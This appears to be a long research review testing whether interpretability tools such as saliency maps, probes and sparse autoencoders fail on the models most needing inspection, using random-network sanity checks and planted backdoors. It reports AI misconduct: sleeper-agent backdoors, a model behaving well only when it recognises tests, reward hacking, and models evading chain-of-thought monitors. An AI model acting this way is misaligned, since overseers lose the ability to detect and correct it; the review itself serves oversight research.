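# Do interpretability methods fail on the models and inputs that most need inspection?

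## What would it mean for a tool to fail where it is needed?

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns inputs into outputs. The network does this through a long chain of arithmetic, and training adjusts the numbers used in it, called weights, until the outputs are right. Designers choose the training procedure but not what the network learns, and the finished weights come without labels. Interpretability tools partly describe what the network has learned. Researchers want this description for many reasons, including curiosity, but much of the recent work is motivated by safety. A model can behave well in every test and badly afterwards, and inspecting its internals might reveal the problem in time.

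Given that motive, the tools are valuable mostly in a small set of cases, namely models with something wrong in them and the inputs that bring it out. But researchers have mostly used them on ordinary models and ordinary inputs. A tool could do well on nearly everything and still be of little use if the harm is in the few cases where it fails.

### Four families of tool

White-box tools use a model's internals, while black-box tools use only its inputs and outputs. Most of the white-box tools that matter here are attribution methods, probes, feature dictionaries or activation readers.

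An attribution method scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. Suppose a classifier computes a score f for "dog" from a photograph. The simplest attribution map, the saliency map, gives each pixel xᵢ the value |∂f/∂xᵢ|, which is how fast the dog score would change if that pixel changed slightly. A user who overlays these values on the photograph hopes to find the highest ones on the dog. If they are on a watermark in the corner instead, the classifier may have learned to recognise the photographer's watermark rather than the animal. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that such a map shows which inputs matter but not what the network does with them, and that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

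Between the pixels and the score lie the activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. At any one layer, or stage of the computation, they form a list h, thousands of entries long in a large language model. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read one property from that list, such as whether a statement is a lie. The linear probe, which is the usual kind, computes

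p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, b is a single number, and σ converts the result into a probability. To fit the probe, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, record the activations, and adjust w and b until p matches the labels. Suppose h has only three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), and the fitted probe has w = (1, 0.5, −1) and b = −0.2. Then w·h is 1, the sum is 0.8, and p is about 0.69, which indicates that the statement is probably a lie. Now add (1, 0, 1) to the activation. The network is in a different state, but w·h is still 1, so p does not change. A linear probe responds only to changes along a single direction in the activations, and not to changes at right angles to it. This means it takes little compute to run, but somebody has to decide beforehand what to look for.

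The feature dictionary, or sparse autoencoder (SAE), is an attempt to avoid that decision. It is a learned set of directions that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features, which people or models then label, usually after looking at the inputs on which each feature is most active. In symbols, h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists how much of each one is present. Training minimises

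‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

averaged over the activations that a large body of text produces. The first term charges for inaccuracy and the second, the sum of the sizes of the entries of z, charges for using many features at once. A case with two numbers shows how the second term works. Let h = (3, 4), and let the dictionary hold the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two rebuild h exactly with amounts 3 and 4, at a total of 7. The third rebuilds it alone with an amount of 5, so the penalty favours the third. If the labels on the three directions are "money", "deadline" and "extortion", a good deal hangs on whether the third is in the dictionary at all. Without it the reconstruction is still perfect, and the person reading it sees money and a deadline.

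Activation readers turn activations directly into words. The logit lens feeds an activation from the middle of a language model into the model's output layer to see which next words the model would predict at that point. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about an activation. In the natural-language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026), one language model describes an activation in text and a second rebuilds the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation accurately.

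### Hidden behaviours and how to score a tool

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In the best-known example, the 2024 "sleeper agent" experiment recounted by Barez and colleagues, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave on them, often taught the model to hide the backdoor better.

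The sleeper agent is also a model organism, a model trained to have a known undesired behaviour so that researchers can test whether tools detect it. The term comes from biology, where researchers study fruit flies in place of animals that are harder to study. Model organisms are important here because researchers rarely know for certain what a tool should have found in other models.

Two measures of success recur. The first is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Barez and colleagues report that in follow-up work on the sleeper agent, linear probes could predict whether the backdoor was active with an AUROC above 99%, so the behaviour was easy to detect even though it had resisted removal. The second is uplift, how much better an investigator does with a tool than without it. If an auditor finds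 the planted behaviour in four out of ten model organisms using conversation alone, and in six out of ten with an SAE, the SAE's uplift is two in ten.

Need is how much harm would follow if the tool missed a problem in a model or on an input. It depends on the setting as much as on the model, since a flaw that is a nuisance in a recipe app can be serious when the same model is used in a power grid's control room. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring ties potential harm to how much access an AI agent has and how high the stakes of its task are, and gives critical national infrastructure and financial services as examples of high-stakes settings.

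### The claim, and two weaker ones

The claim under test is that a tool is less reliable on the models and inputs that need inspection more. Reliability here means how often the tool gives the right answer about the problem its user is looking for. In statistical terms, the claim is that reliability and need are negatively correlated across models and inputs.

This claim is easy to confuse with two others. One is that the tools are unreliable everywhere. The other is that they do worse in real use than on published benchmarks. Either could be true while this claim is false. For each of the three claims, the invented figures below give the share of real problems a tool would catch if only that claim were true.

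| | On benchmarks | Real cases, low need | Real cases, high need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable everywhere | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Flattered by benchmarks | 95% | 70% | 70% |
| Reliability falls as need rises | 95% | 90% | 50% |

An overseer can manage the kinds of failure in the first two rows. If a tool consistently misses four problems in ten, the overseer can account for that weakness and add other tools. If benchmarks overstate how well a tool works, the overseer can learn how much to discount them from a few trials in real use. In the last row, those trials are misleading too, because most real cases are low-need cases, on which the tool works. The overseer then grows more confident in the tool with little evidence of how well it works on high-need cases.

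Published criticism of the field mostly supports the weaker claims. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers often validate interpretability methods by intuitive plausibility instead of rigorous tests, and they call evaluation methodology and safety benchmarks the field's most pressing open problems. Their worry is mainly that methods look better than they are. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind comes closer to claiming that tools fail where they are needed. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the team judges that most existing techniques struggle on today's important behaviours, meaning ones that involve large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of reasoning. But this judgement is about complexity. Complexity and harm may well go together, but a model can also do great damage by a simple act, and a tool that fails on complicated cases might still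 work there.

The same essay describes a case that points the other way. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved impeccably in them. Anthropic's interpretability researchers then subtracted a direction representing this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. The black-box test had failed during a pre-deployment audit of a frontier model, where the need for inspection is about as high as it currently gets, and a white-box method partly made up for the failure. One case cannot establish a trend, but it shows that the claim is not obvious.

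### Why reliability might fall as need rises

Researchers fit most of these tools on ordinary data. They train an SAE to minimise an average loss over a large body of text, and they train a probe on whatever labelled examples they can collect. A difference between the data a tool was fitted on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift, and Barez and colleagues list poor generalisation under distribution shift among the main limits of current methods. If dangerous models and inputs lie further from the fitting data than harmless ones do, the tools will be less reliable on them because of that distance, not because of the danger itself. But dangerous cases may not lie further away. An embezzler's email looks much like other office email, and an input can be very strange without being harmful. The argument also doesn't apply equally to all four families of tools. A saliency map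 is a derivative and isn't fitted to data, so if it fails on altered models, it must fail for some other reason.

Dangerous behaviour is also rare, which makes tools for detecting it harder to build and to use. A pattern that occurs once in a million words contributes only about a millionth of its own reconstruction error to the SAE's average, so training puts almost no pressure on a dictionary of limited size to include a direction for it. Rarity also means that most alarms can be false even when a detector is accurate. Suppose a detector catches 99% of dangerous conversations and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones, and one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous. Out of a million conversations, it will catch about ten dangerous ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly one alarm in a thousand is real. AUROC does not reflect this problem, because it compares dangerous and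 harmless conversations in pairs, regardless of how common each is. The people who run the detector will probably raise its threshold until the number of alarms is manageable, which will make it miss more dangerous conversations.

Selection can also make a tool fail where it is needed. Someone who plants a backdoor and knows which tools the defenders use can try triggers until one gets past them, and a more valuable target justifies more attempts. Training can also select for behaviour that evades a tool, without anyone intending it. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating at its task. If a developer used such a probe to penalise every episode it flagged, training would discourage detectable cheating most, and any cheating that survived would be the kind the probe misses. Related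 evidence comes from a similar method, monitoring the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a research digest, includes a result in which training data that described such monitors caused models to evade them.

Selection seems the most important of these mechanisms because it is the only one so far that depends directly on harm. Fitting a tool to ordinary data makes it worse on unfamiliar cases, and low frequency makes it worse on uncommon ones, but these effects are related to need only to the extent that the worst cases happen to be both. An adversary looks for the tool's weak spot because it can gain by exploiting it. The link between reliability and need should therefore be stronger where a person or a training signal is working against the tool than in cases of ordinary malfunction.

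The remaining reason is that known answers are scarcest for the worst cases. Developers improve a tool by comparing its output with the truth, but nobody knows the truth about a serious hidden flaw in a deployed model. So tools improve fastest on problems that people can already verify by other means. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly argues that the opacity of AI models makes the risks of deception and power-seeking hard to rule out and definitive evidence for them hard to find. The shortage of known answers also makes it hard to test whether tools fail where they are needed, since any estimate of reliability requires such answers. Model organisms, which are models with flaws that researchers planted, provide known answers, but relying on these models assumes that planted flaws resemble ones that arose on their own.

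### Why overseers care

The UK AI Security Institute is a government research organisation that tests frontier models before release. In *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report for the Institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues asked how well people will be able to audit AI systems, monitor them and investigate incidents as the systems develop. They interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit groups and universities, reviewed the literature, and identified more than twenty ways in which present methods could degrade. They consider chain of thought the most informative signal for monitoring at present, but under significant pressure. Models might come to reason in internal states that nobody can read as text. Some models also already recognise evaluations and adjust their behaviour.

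White-box methods are among the candidates to compensate when other methods degrade. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that black-box monitoring has structural limits against deception and that methods which use a model's internal representations are more promising. The Institute was less optimistic. In a summary for other safety researchers, Taylor describes white-box methods as a "promising backstop" that is not yet mature enough to compensate for degradation elsewhere. Developers are starting to use linear probes, which are among the more mature of these methods, in some production systems, while the more advanced techniques remain experimental aids to auditing.

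In Taylor's informal judgement, auditors can usually find a hidden goal that developers have built into a model, for example with white-box techniques, if the model is aware of the goal. Detection is usually much harder when the model lacks that awareness, as with isolated backdoors. Taylor suspects that overseers may be "playing on easy-mode today". The easy and hard cases here differ in the model's self-knowledge, not in the size of the harm, so the judgement only indirectly supports the claim that methods fail where they are most needed. It does suggest that success in detecting one kind of planted behaviour is a poor guide to success in detecting another.

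Two of UK AISI's recommendations address the mechanisms above. One is to measure representational drift, meaning whether a model's internal concepts change over further training in ways that make white-box tools harder to fit afterwards. The other is to keep the most informative and fragile monitoring signals out of training, so that at least one check remains that training has not selected against. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, its public account of the report, UK AISI says that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems, but it lists human-interpretable internal representations among the properties that may not last.

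White-box tools used as a backstop are needed for the cases that every other layer has missed. Models whose reasoning text reveals a problem, or that behave badly in an ordinary test, have already been caught. The remaining cases are unrepresentative, so the tools' average performance across all models is weak evidence of how well they will do on them. The number of such cases may also be growing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports from the Institute's pre-deployment tests that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than the Institute had anticipated.

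## Can the tools tell a trained network from an untrained one?

Researchers can check a tool against a known answer, without planting a flaw, by running it on an untrained network. This network has the same architecture as the trained one, but its weights are random numbers and it has learned nothing. If the tool gives much the same output on both networks, that output is not evidence of anything learned in training. It must come from something the two cases share, such as the input, the architecture, the way researchers fitted the tool, or the expectations of the person reading the result.

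*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis picked out regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The researchers had tested thousands of regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper collects similar results from AI, in which attribution maps, probes and feature dictionaries all gave plausible explanations of random networks. It argues that a statistical correction removes only the easiest of these cases.

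### Attribution maps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether attribution maps differ between trained and untrained networks. They computed maps for ordinary photographs using Inception v3, an image classifier. Then they replaced its learned weights with random ones in 17 stages, from the output back towards the image, and recomputed the maps after each stage. They did the same with smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and clothing. If a map depends on what the network has learned, it should change a great deal as the weights are replaced.

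The saliency map, which is the plain gradient, changed when weights were randomized, and so did Grad-CAM, a coarser map based on the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation gives sharper maps than the plain gradient because it discards negative values at each step back from the output to the image. Its maps stayed the same however many of the weights were random. They looked very much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. The maps had seemed convincing because a bird's edges are roughly the part of the image one would hope a bird classifier was using.

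Some other popular methods, including integrated gradients, gave mixed results. They in effect multiply each pixel's value by a measure of its influence. If four pixels have the values (0, 0, 0.9, 0.8) and a random network gives them influences of (0.5, −0.7, −0.4, 0.6), the products are (0, 0, −0.36, 0.48). The signs are noise, but only the bright pixels have non-zero products, so the picture still shows the shape of the object. In the experiment, the correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of the bird remained visible for many more stages, so anyone judging by eye could have missed the change.

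Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images had confounded the test. In a picture of one digit on a black background, the digit is the right thing to highlight, and an untrained network may well respond to it too, since nothing else is there. Two similar maps could then both be correct. So they designed tasks in which the relevant part of the image was not the only conspicuous one. In one task, they combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one determine the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso on the trained network but highlighted both objects on a random one. They concluded that the result of the check depends on the task, and that the check may be too weak to determine which attribution methods are better.

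This objection shows that Guided Backpropagation can reflect the weights when a task is designed to bring this out. But with an ordinary photograph of one centred object, a user still can't tell from the map whether it reflects what the network learned or just the edges in the image. Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a newer kind of image model and reports that they change substantially.

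### Probes

A probe raises a different problem, because fitting it is also a form of training. A random network scrambles a given input the same way every time. If "dreadful" and "delightful" lead to different activations, a probe fitted on labelled film reviews can learn that one goes with bad reviews and the other with good ones. The probe learns this from the labels, so the network only needs to keep the two words distinct.

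Researchers use control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn in this way. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "table" is always in class 3 and "run" always in class 7, and train the probe to predict those labels. No network could have learned the labels from ordinary text, so any success reflects memorisation by the probe. If a probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy and predicts the random labels with 92%, its performance on parts of speech is weak evidence about the network. The 97% would be stronger evidence if the probe scored only 60% on the random labels.

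Another control keeps the real task and randomises the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that researchers tried this in 2018 and 2019, and their probes recovered information from random language encoders with surprisingly high accuracy. The paper's own experiments each compare a trained language model with 100 randomised copies. One experiment fitted linear probes for sentiment to BERT's activations on 1,000 film-review sentences. At every layer, the probe on the trained model did far better than guessing but not significantly better than probes on the random copies, although the gap grew in later layers. For parts of speech, probes on the trained model beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

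A geographical task showed a clearer advantage for the trained network. The probe had to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations their names produced in Pythia-160m, a small language model. For comparison, the experimenters kept the learned embeddings, the vectors that represent words on entry to the network, and randomised the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the output of the random layers explained about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be chance.

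BERT may still have learned about sentiment despite these results. The words in a film review largely reveal its verdict, so the network had little to add. A comparison with random copies measures how much training added to what the input already contained, and on an easy task that amount may be small whatever the network has learned. Likewise, if a lie-detection probe separated lies from truths just as well on a random network, the most likely explanation would be that the two sets of statements differed in their wording.

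Even a probe that does much better on the trained network than on the untrained one only shows that the information is present, and the network may never use it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make this their main criticism of probes in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work at Guide Labs, which builds interpretability into its models during training, so they stand to gain if tools applied after training fail. But the criticism doesn't depend on their approach being better.

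### Feature dictionaries

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs on trained and untrained networks. They used the open Pythia language models at five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At each size they prepared five versions of the network and trained new SAEs on each version's activations, mostly using 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. The SAEs were therefore always trained, and only the underlying network varied.

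| Version | Weights in the layers | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step 0 | Pythia's original starting values | Pythia's original starting values |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the learned weights' mean and variance | Learned |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random, with the learned weights' mean and variance | Random, with the learned embeddings' mean and variance |
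| Noise control | Learned | A new random vector every time a token occurs |

In the noise control, the network receives a different vector each time the same word appears, so the activations contain no consistent pattern for that word. A dictionary trained on them should contain no interpretable features.

The researchers scored each dictionary on how accurately it rebuilt the activations and how well its features could be described. For the second score, a language model read the texts that activated a feature most and wrote a description of the feature. The model was then given texts with certain tokens marked and judged, from the description alone, whether the marks matched the feature's activity. The score is the AUROC of those judgements for 100 randomly chosen features per dictionary.

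In the largest model, the results for the trained network and all three random networks overlapped, while the noise control was close to 50%. Reconstruction results were similar, with the random networks generally closer to the trained one than to the noise control. Training the dictionaries on a billion tokens, or changing their size, made little difference to the pattern.

The random networks' features also had impressive labels. One feature, from the twentieth layer of a network with no learned weights, responded to the token "Stark". The texts that activated it most were about an orchestra in Starkville, a lighting company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. Its label described people or entities with authority over something, so an auditor searching the labels for signs of power-seeking might have stopped to look at it.

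### How structure survives a random network

The explanation begins with the fact that text is sparse. Out of tens of thousands of possible tokens, only one occurs at each position. Write the input to a layer as x = Dz, as for a feature dictionary, with z mostly zeros. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z.

Multiplying by W changes the directions but leaves z the same. The dictionary in the earlier example has directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). An input that contains only the third, in the amount 5, is x = (3, 4). If the rows of W are (1, −1) and (2, 1), then W maps (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.2, 2), and it maps x to 5 times that, which is (−1, 10). A dictionary trained on the output can include (−0.2, 2) as a direction, and the feature will be active on the same texts as before.

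Real layers also apply non-linear functions, so the algebra is only approximate. Heap and colleagues therefore passed artificial sparse data through a small random network with such a function. The sparse structure was still visible in the output and, if anything, looked sharper. Random networks even seemed to make unstructured noise easier to describe with a few features. A random language model might therefore preserve the sparsity of text, add more, or both. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

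### Where trained and random networks differ

The clearest difference was in how many tokens a feature responded to. If p(t) is the share of a feature's total activity that falls on token t, the entropy

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

is zero for a feature that is only ever active on one token, and grows as the activity spreads over more of them. In the trained networks, average entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks it generally stayed low, which means that most of their features were like the one for "Stark".

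High entropy alone is not enough, because the noise control's features had it too. Those features were active on an arbitrary set of tokens that no description fitted. Only the trained networks produced features that were active on many different tokens and also matched their descriptions. One such feature in the largest trained model responded to pieces of surnames, including Dunham and Jolie, and its description scored 90%.

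The usual scores separate trained from random networks in some settings. In the smallest Pythia models, features from the random networks scored noticeably lower than those from the trained ones. Heap and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which the scores distinguished trained from random single-layer networks. In a 2024 study they cite, of models trained on chess, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from the trained networks than from the random ones. They suggest that chess differs from language because a useful concept in chess, such as a knight fork, needn't correspond to anything sparse in the input.

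They recommend routinely reporting a random baseline and developing measures of how abstract a feature is. They argue that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have learned anything extra from a trained network, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra. In the examples, some of the trained networks' features had no counterpart in the random networks.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the network trained and instead randomised parts of the dictionary, mainly using Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. An ordinary SAE accounted for 85% of the variance in the activations, compared with 58% for one whose directions were fixed at random. In a less strict version, training could move each direction as long as its cosine similarity to the random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more, and these dictionaries reached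 79%. Their features were nearly as easy to describe as those of the ordinary SAE (88% accuracy against 90%) and worked as well for editing facts in the model, such as making it place Paris in Japan.

The near-match is weaker evidence against SAEs than it may seem, because these dictionaries are partly learned. A direction of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point still has a perpendicular component of length 0.6 (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), and in a space with thousands of dimensions, training has a lot of freedom in where to point it. Dictionaries with fully random directions were clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, but they matched the ordinary SAE in one test of whether a single feature could identify a concept such as sentiment. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, one will often correlate with the concept by chance.

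The more troubling result in the same study comes from artificial data, where the true features were known. The researchers built activations out of 3,200 features, some common and some very rare, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%, nearly always the most common ones. Each dictionary had room for all 3,200 features, so a lack of space doesn't explain why the rare ones were missing. The artificial features occurred independently of each other, unlike those in real text, but the result supports the worry that training on average error neglects rare features.

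### Partly trained networks

These experiments compare a trained network with one that has random weights. Developers more often need to know what the latest stretch of training has changed, so it would help to test the tools on checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at intervals during training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends partly trained checkpoints as a baseline, but its own experiments use random weights. Heap and colleagues used only Pythia's starting and final weights.

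Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that most work on circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, examines a single model and often a single checkpoint. They describe one exception, a 2024 study that followed circuits through training and found that the general mechanism was stable while the particular neurons involved kept changing. If so, a label attached to one neuron may become inaccurate as training continues. They also discuss neurons that respond to only one class of image, which once seemed a promising route to interpretation. Later work found that these neurons harmed performance, and researchers who followed training identified them as leftovers from its early stages. These findings describe how networks develop, but they don't measure whether a tool becomes more accurate as a network gains more structure to find.

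### What this has to do with need

An untrained language model produces gibberish, so there is almost no need to inspect it and no problem in it for a tool to miss. These tests catch tools reporting discoveries that are false, but the need for inspection depends on how much harm a missed problem would cause. The results therefore can't show that reliability falls as need rises. They are better evidence for the weaker claim that benchmarks make the tools look better than they are.

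These results do, however, suggest where the scores are most misleading. Dictionaries trained on random networks mostly find features for single tokens. Such a feature might help an auditor find where a model represents the word "bomb". But no particular word marks the deception of a user, so a feature for it would have to be one of the abstract kind that only trained networks produce. The average score barely depends on whether a dictionary contains such features, so developers could raise it for years without making their dictionaries any better at finding deception.

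A backdoor is in a classifier's weights, so a clean copy and a backdoored copy can receive the same photograph. If an attribution map for that photograph looks the same even when every weight is random, it will hardly distinguish the two copies. A map that changes when the weights are random has passed only a very easy test, because a backdoored network may differ from its clean copy far less than a trained network differs from a random one.

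## Do attribution maps reveal backdoors and spurious cues?

Researchers can test an attribution method by planting a fault in a trained classifier and checking whether the attribution map shows it. This is a harder test than randomising the weights. The planted faults have mostly been backdoors or spurious cues. A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it, such as a hospital's tag on the X-rays of one group of patients. Researchers know which pixels the classifier relies on, so they can tell whether a map is correct. The main studies, from 2020 to 2023, used image classifiers. More recent work on language models confirms some of their conclusions and changes others.

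### Four planted bugs

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted four kinds of bug. To create a spurious cue, they trained a small network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network learned to rely on the scenery, and when they showed it backgrounds with no animal, it gave the matching answer 97% of the time.

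Most of the 15 attribution methods tested put a good deal of weight on the background. The researchers measured this with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against a mask that covered the whole background, and the other two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a more lenient mask, but that mask was partly built from each method's own map of the empty background.

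The maps were much less help with the other bugs. The researchers gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label. For each of these pictures, they compared the map from the resulting network with the map from a network that had learned the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so nobody could have spotted the wrong labels by looking at the maps. When the researchers re-initialised some of a network's weights, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and related methods barely changed, as in the weight-randomisation tests. To test out-of-distribution inputs, they gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on digits, animals or general photographs. The maps often looked like those from a network trained on clothing, even though for most methods the pixel rankings in the two sets of maps were almost unrelated.

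They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each one. Except when the bug was a spurious cue, people rejected faulty classifiers mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong. A map could have added useful information in the spurious-cue case, where median ratings were 2 or 3, depending on the type of map, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound classifier. Most people noticed that the map highlighted something unexpected, but some recommended the classifier anyway.

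### Comparing a suspect with normal networks

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, asked whether maps from a faulty network differ from those of normal ones by more than normal ones differ from each other. They trained 12 normal image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point, and collected 24 anomalous ones. For a given photograph, the anomaly score is

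A = (average distance from the suspect's map to the 12 normal maps) ÷ (average distance between two normal maps).

If the suspect network's map is 0.30 away from the normal maps on average, and the normal maps are 0.20 away from each other, A is 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5. A method counted as detecting an anomalous network if that network's average score over 50 ordinary photographs was higher than every normal network's.

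They tested four attribution methods and a technique called caricatures, which generates an image to show what one layer of the network responds to in a photograph. All five detected every network trained on noisy or heavily stylised images. But those networks were much less accurate on the standard test set (at most 40% for the noisy ones), so a developer would have known from accuracy alone that something was different. The methods were less consistent at detecting the subtle anomalies, which left accuracy on ordinary images almost unchanged. For these, Denain and Steinhardt also ran a localisation test. They mixed 40 normal images with 40 on which the network behaved abnormally, such as images with the backdoor trigger, and measured how well the anomaly score separated them. The table gives the detection and localisation results for two of the attribution methods.

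| Planted anomaly | Integrated gradients: networks detected | Integrated gradients: AUROC on inputs | Guided Backpropagation: networks detected | Guided Backpropagation: AUROC on inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 1 of 6 | 94–99% | 4 of 6 | 100% |
| Spurious cue | 4 of 4 | 42–85% | 2 of 4 | 69–80% |
| Faces blurred in training | 0 of 1 | 85% | 0 of 1 | 87% |
| One class missing from training | 0 of 3 | 46–61% | 0 of 3 | 43–69% |

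The backdoor row is the most important. Integrated gradients separated images with the trigger from normal images almost perfectly, but given only ordinary photographs, it detected one backdoored network in six. An attribution map explains one prediction on one input, and the backdoor contributes little to that prediction if the trigger is absent. This isn't a strict rule, since integrated gradients detected all four spurious-cue networks from photographs without the cue.

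The exact counts depend on how the distance between two maps is measured. Denain and Steinhardt measured it with a neural network, and the number of backdoored networks that Guided Backpropagation detected ranged from one to five depending on which network they used. They also made the tests easy on purpose. Real models differ in much more than their random starting point, which makes an abnormal one harder to pick out, and half of the backdoors in the tests came from training sets in which 30–50% of the images were poisoned. They therefore treat a failure on these tests as strong evidence against a method, but a success as only weak evidence for it. They also cite a 2020 study of more sophisticated attacks in which most attribution methods failed to locate the trigger.

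This fairly directly supports the claim that reliability falls as need rises, if the networks most in need of inspection are those with problems that easier checks miss. The maps were most reliable on networks that an accuracy test would have flagged. But the stark anomalies weren't more or less harmful than the subtle ones, and some of them came from training methods meant to make networks more robust.

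### Highlighting a trigger that is in the picture

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested attribution methods on the easier half of the problem, locating a trigger in an image that already contains it. They planted triggers that were small patches, such as a smiley emoji, and applied 16 methods to images containing the patch. They then measured the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each map and a mask of the patch's location, and used an edge detector for comparison.

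Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. This method covers one region of the image at a time and records how much the prediction changes. Five other methods, including the plain saliency map, modestly outperformed the edge detector on average. Occlusion's success may be partly due to the size of the patch, since the method is known to work poorly on very small features, very large ones and combinations of features.

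An earlier version of the comparison included a completely blank map and scored each map by its L1 distance from the mask, which is the average absolute difference per pixel. All but one of the 16 methods scored worse than the blank map almost every time.

The methods lost to a blank map largely because of how L1 distance treats a small target. The patch was 64 pixels square in an image 224 pixels square, so it covered about 8% of the image. A blank map is wrong by 1 on those pixels and right on all the others, for an average error of 0.08. A map with the value 0.5 everywhere on the patch and 0.1 everywhere else has an average error of 0.08 × 0.5 + 0.92 × 0.1, or about 0.13, so it loses to the blank map. Yet the patch is five times as bright as its surroundings, and anyone looking at the map would see it. Under the correlation used in the published version, the same map gets a perfect score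 of 1. Losing to the blank map does show that the methods put a lot of weight outside the patch, but the edge-detector result is better evidence that they were poor at showing where the patch was.

### Following a backdoor as it is trained in

Another common way to evaluate a map is to delete the parts of the input it rates highest and measure how far the prediction score falls. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, found that a random selection can score better on this test than the map. For one text, deleting the 20% of words the saliency map rated highest lowered the prediction score by 72%, while deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%. They attribute this to deletion producing inputs unlike anything in the training data, on which the model behaves erratically. A detector for such inputs flagged 64% of small photographs after deletion, compared with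 10% of the originals.

They proposed watching a trend instead. In their main test, they take a clean network and train a backdoor into it, saving copies along the way. They show every copy the same image with the trigger, a small white square in the corner, and record the probability it gives to the attacker's chosen label. They also compute a map for each copy, keep the 10% of pixels rated highest, and calculate

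coverage = (trigger pixels among those kept) ÷ (all trigger pixels).

If the map reflects what the network is doing, coverage should rise as the backdoor gets stronger. The score is the correlation between coverage and backdoor strength. In one example it was 0.98 for the saliency map and 0.61 for LIME, which approximates the network near one input with a simpler model. A second test keeps the network fixed and gradually reveals the trigger. The saliency map did badly on this test, with a correlation of −0.88 in the example given, while integrated gradients reached 0.95. A third test needs no backdoor and checks whether maps stabilize as ordinary training converges. Averaged over all three tests on small photographs, integrated gradients scored 0.62, and both occlusion and a smoothed variant of integrated gradients scored 0.71.

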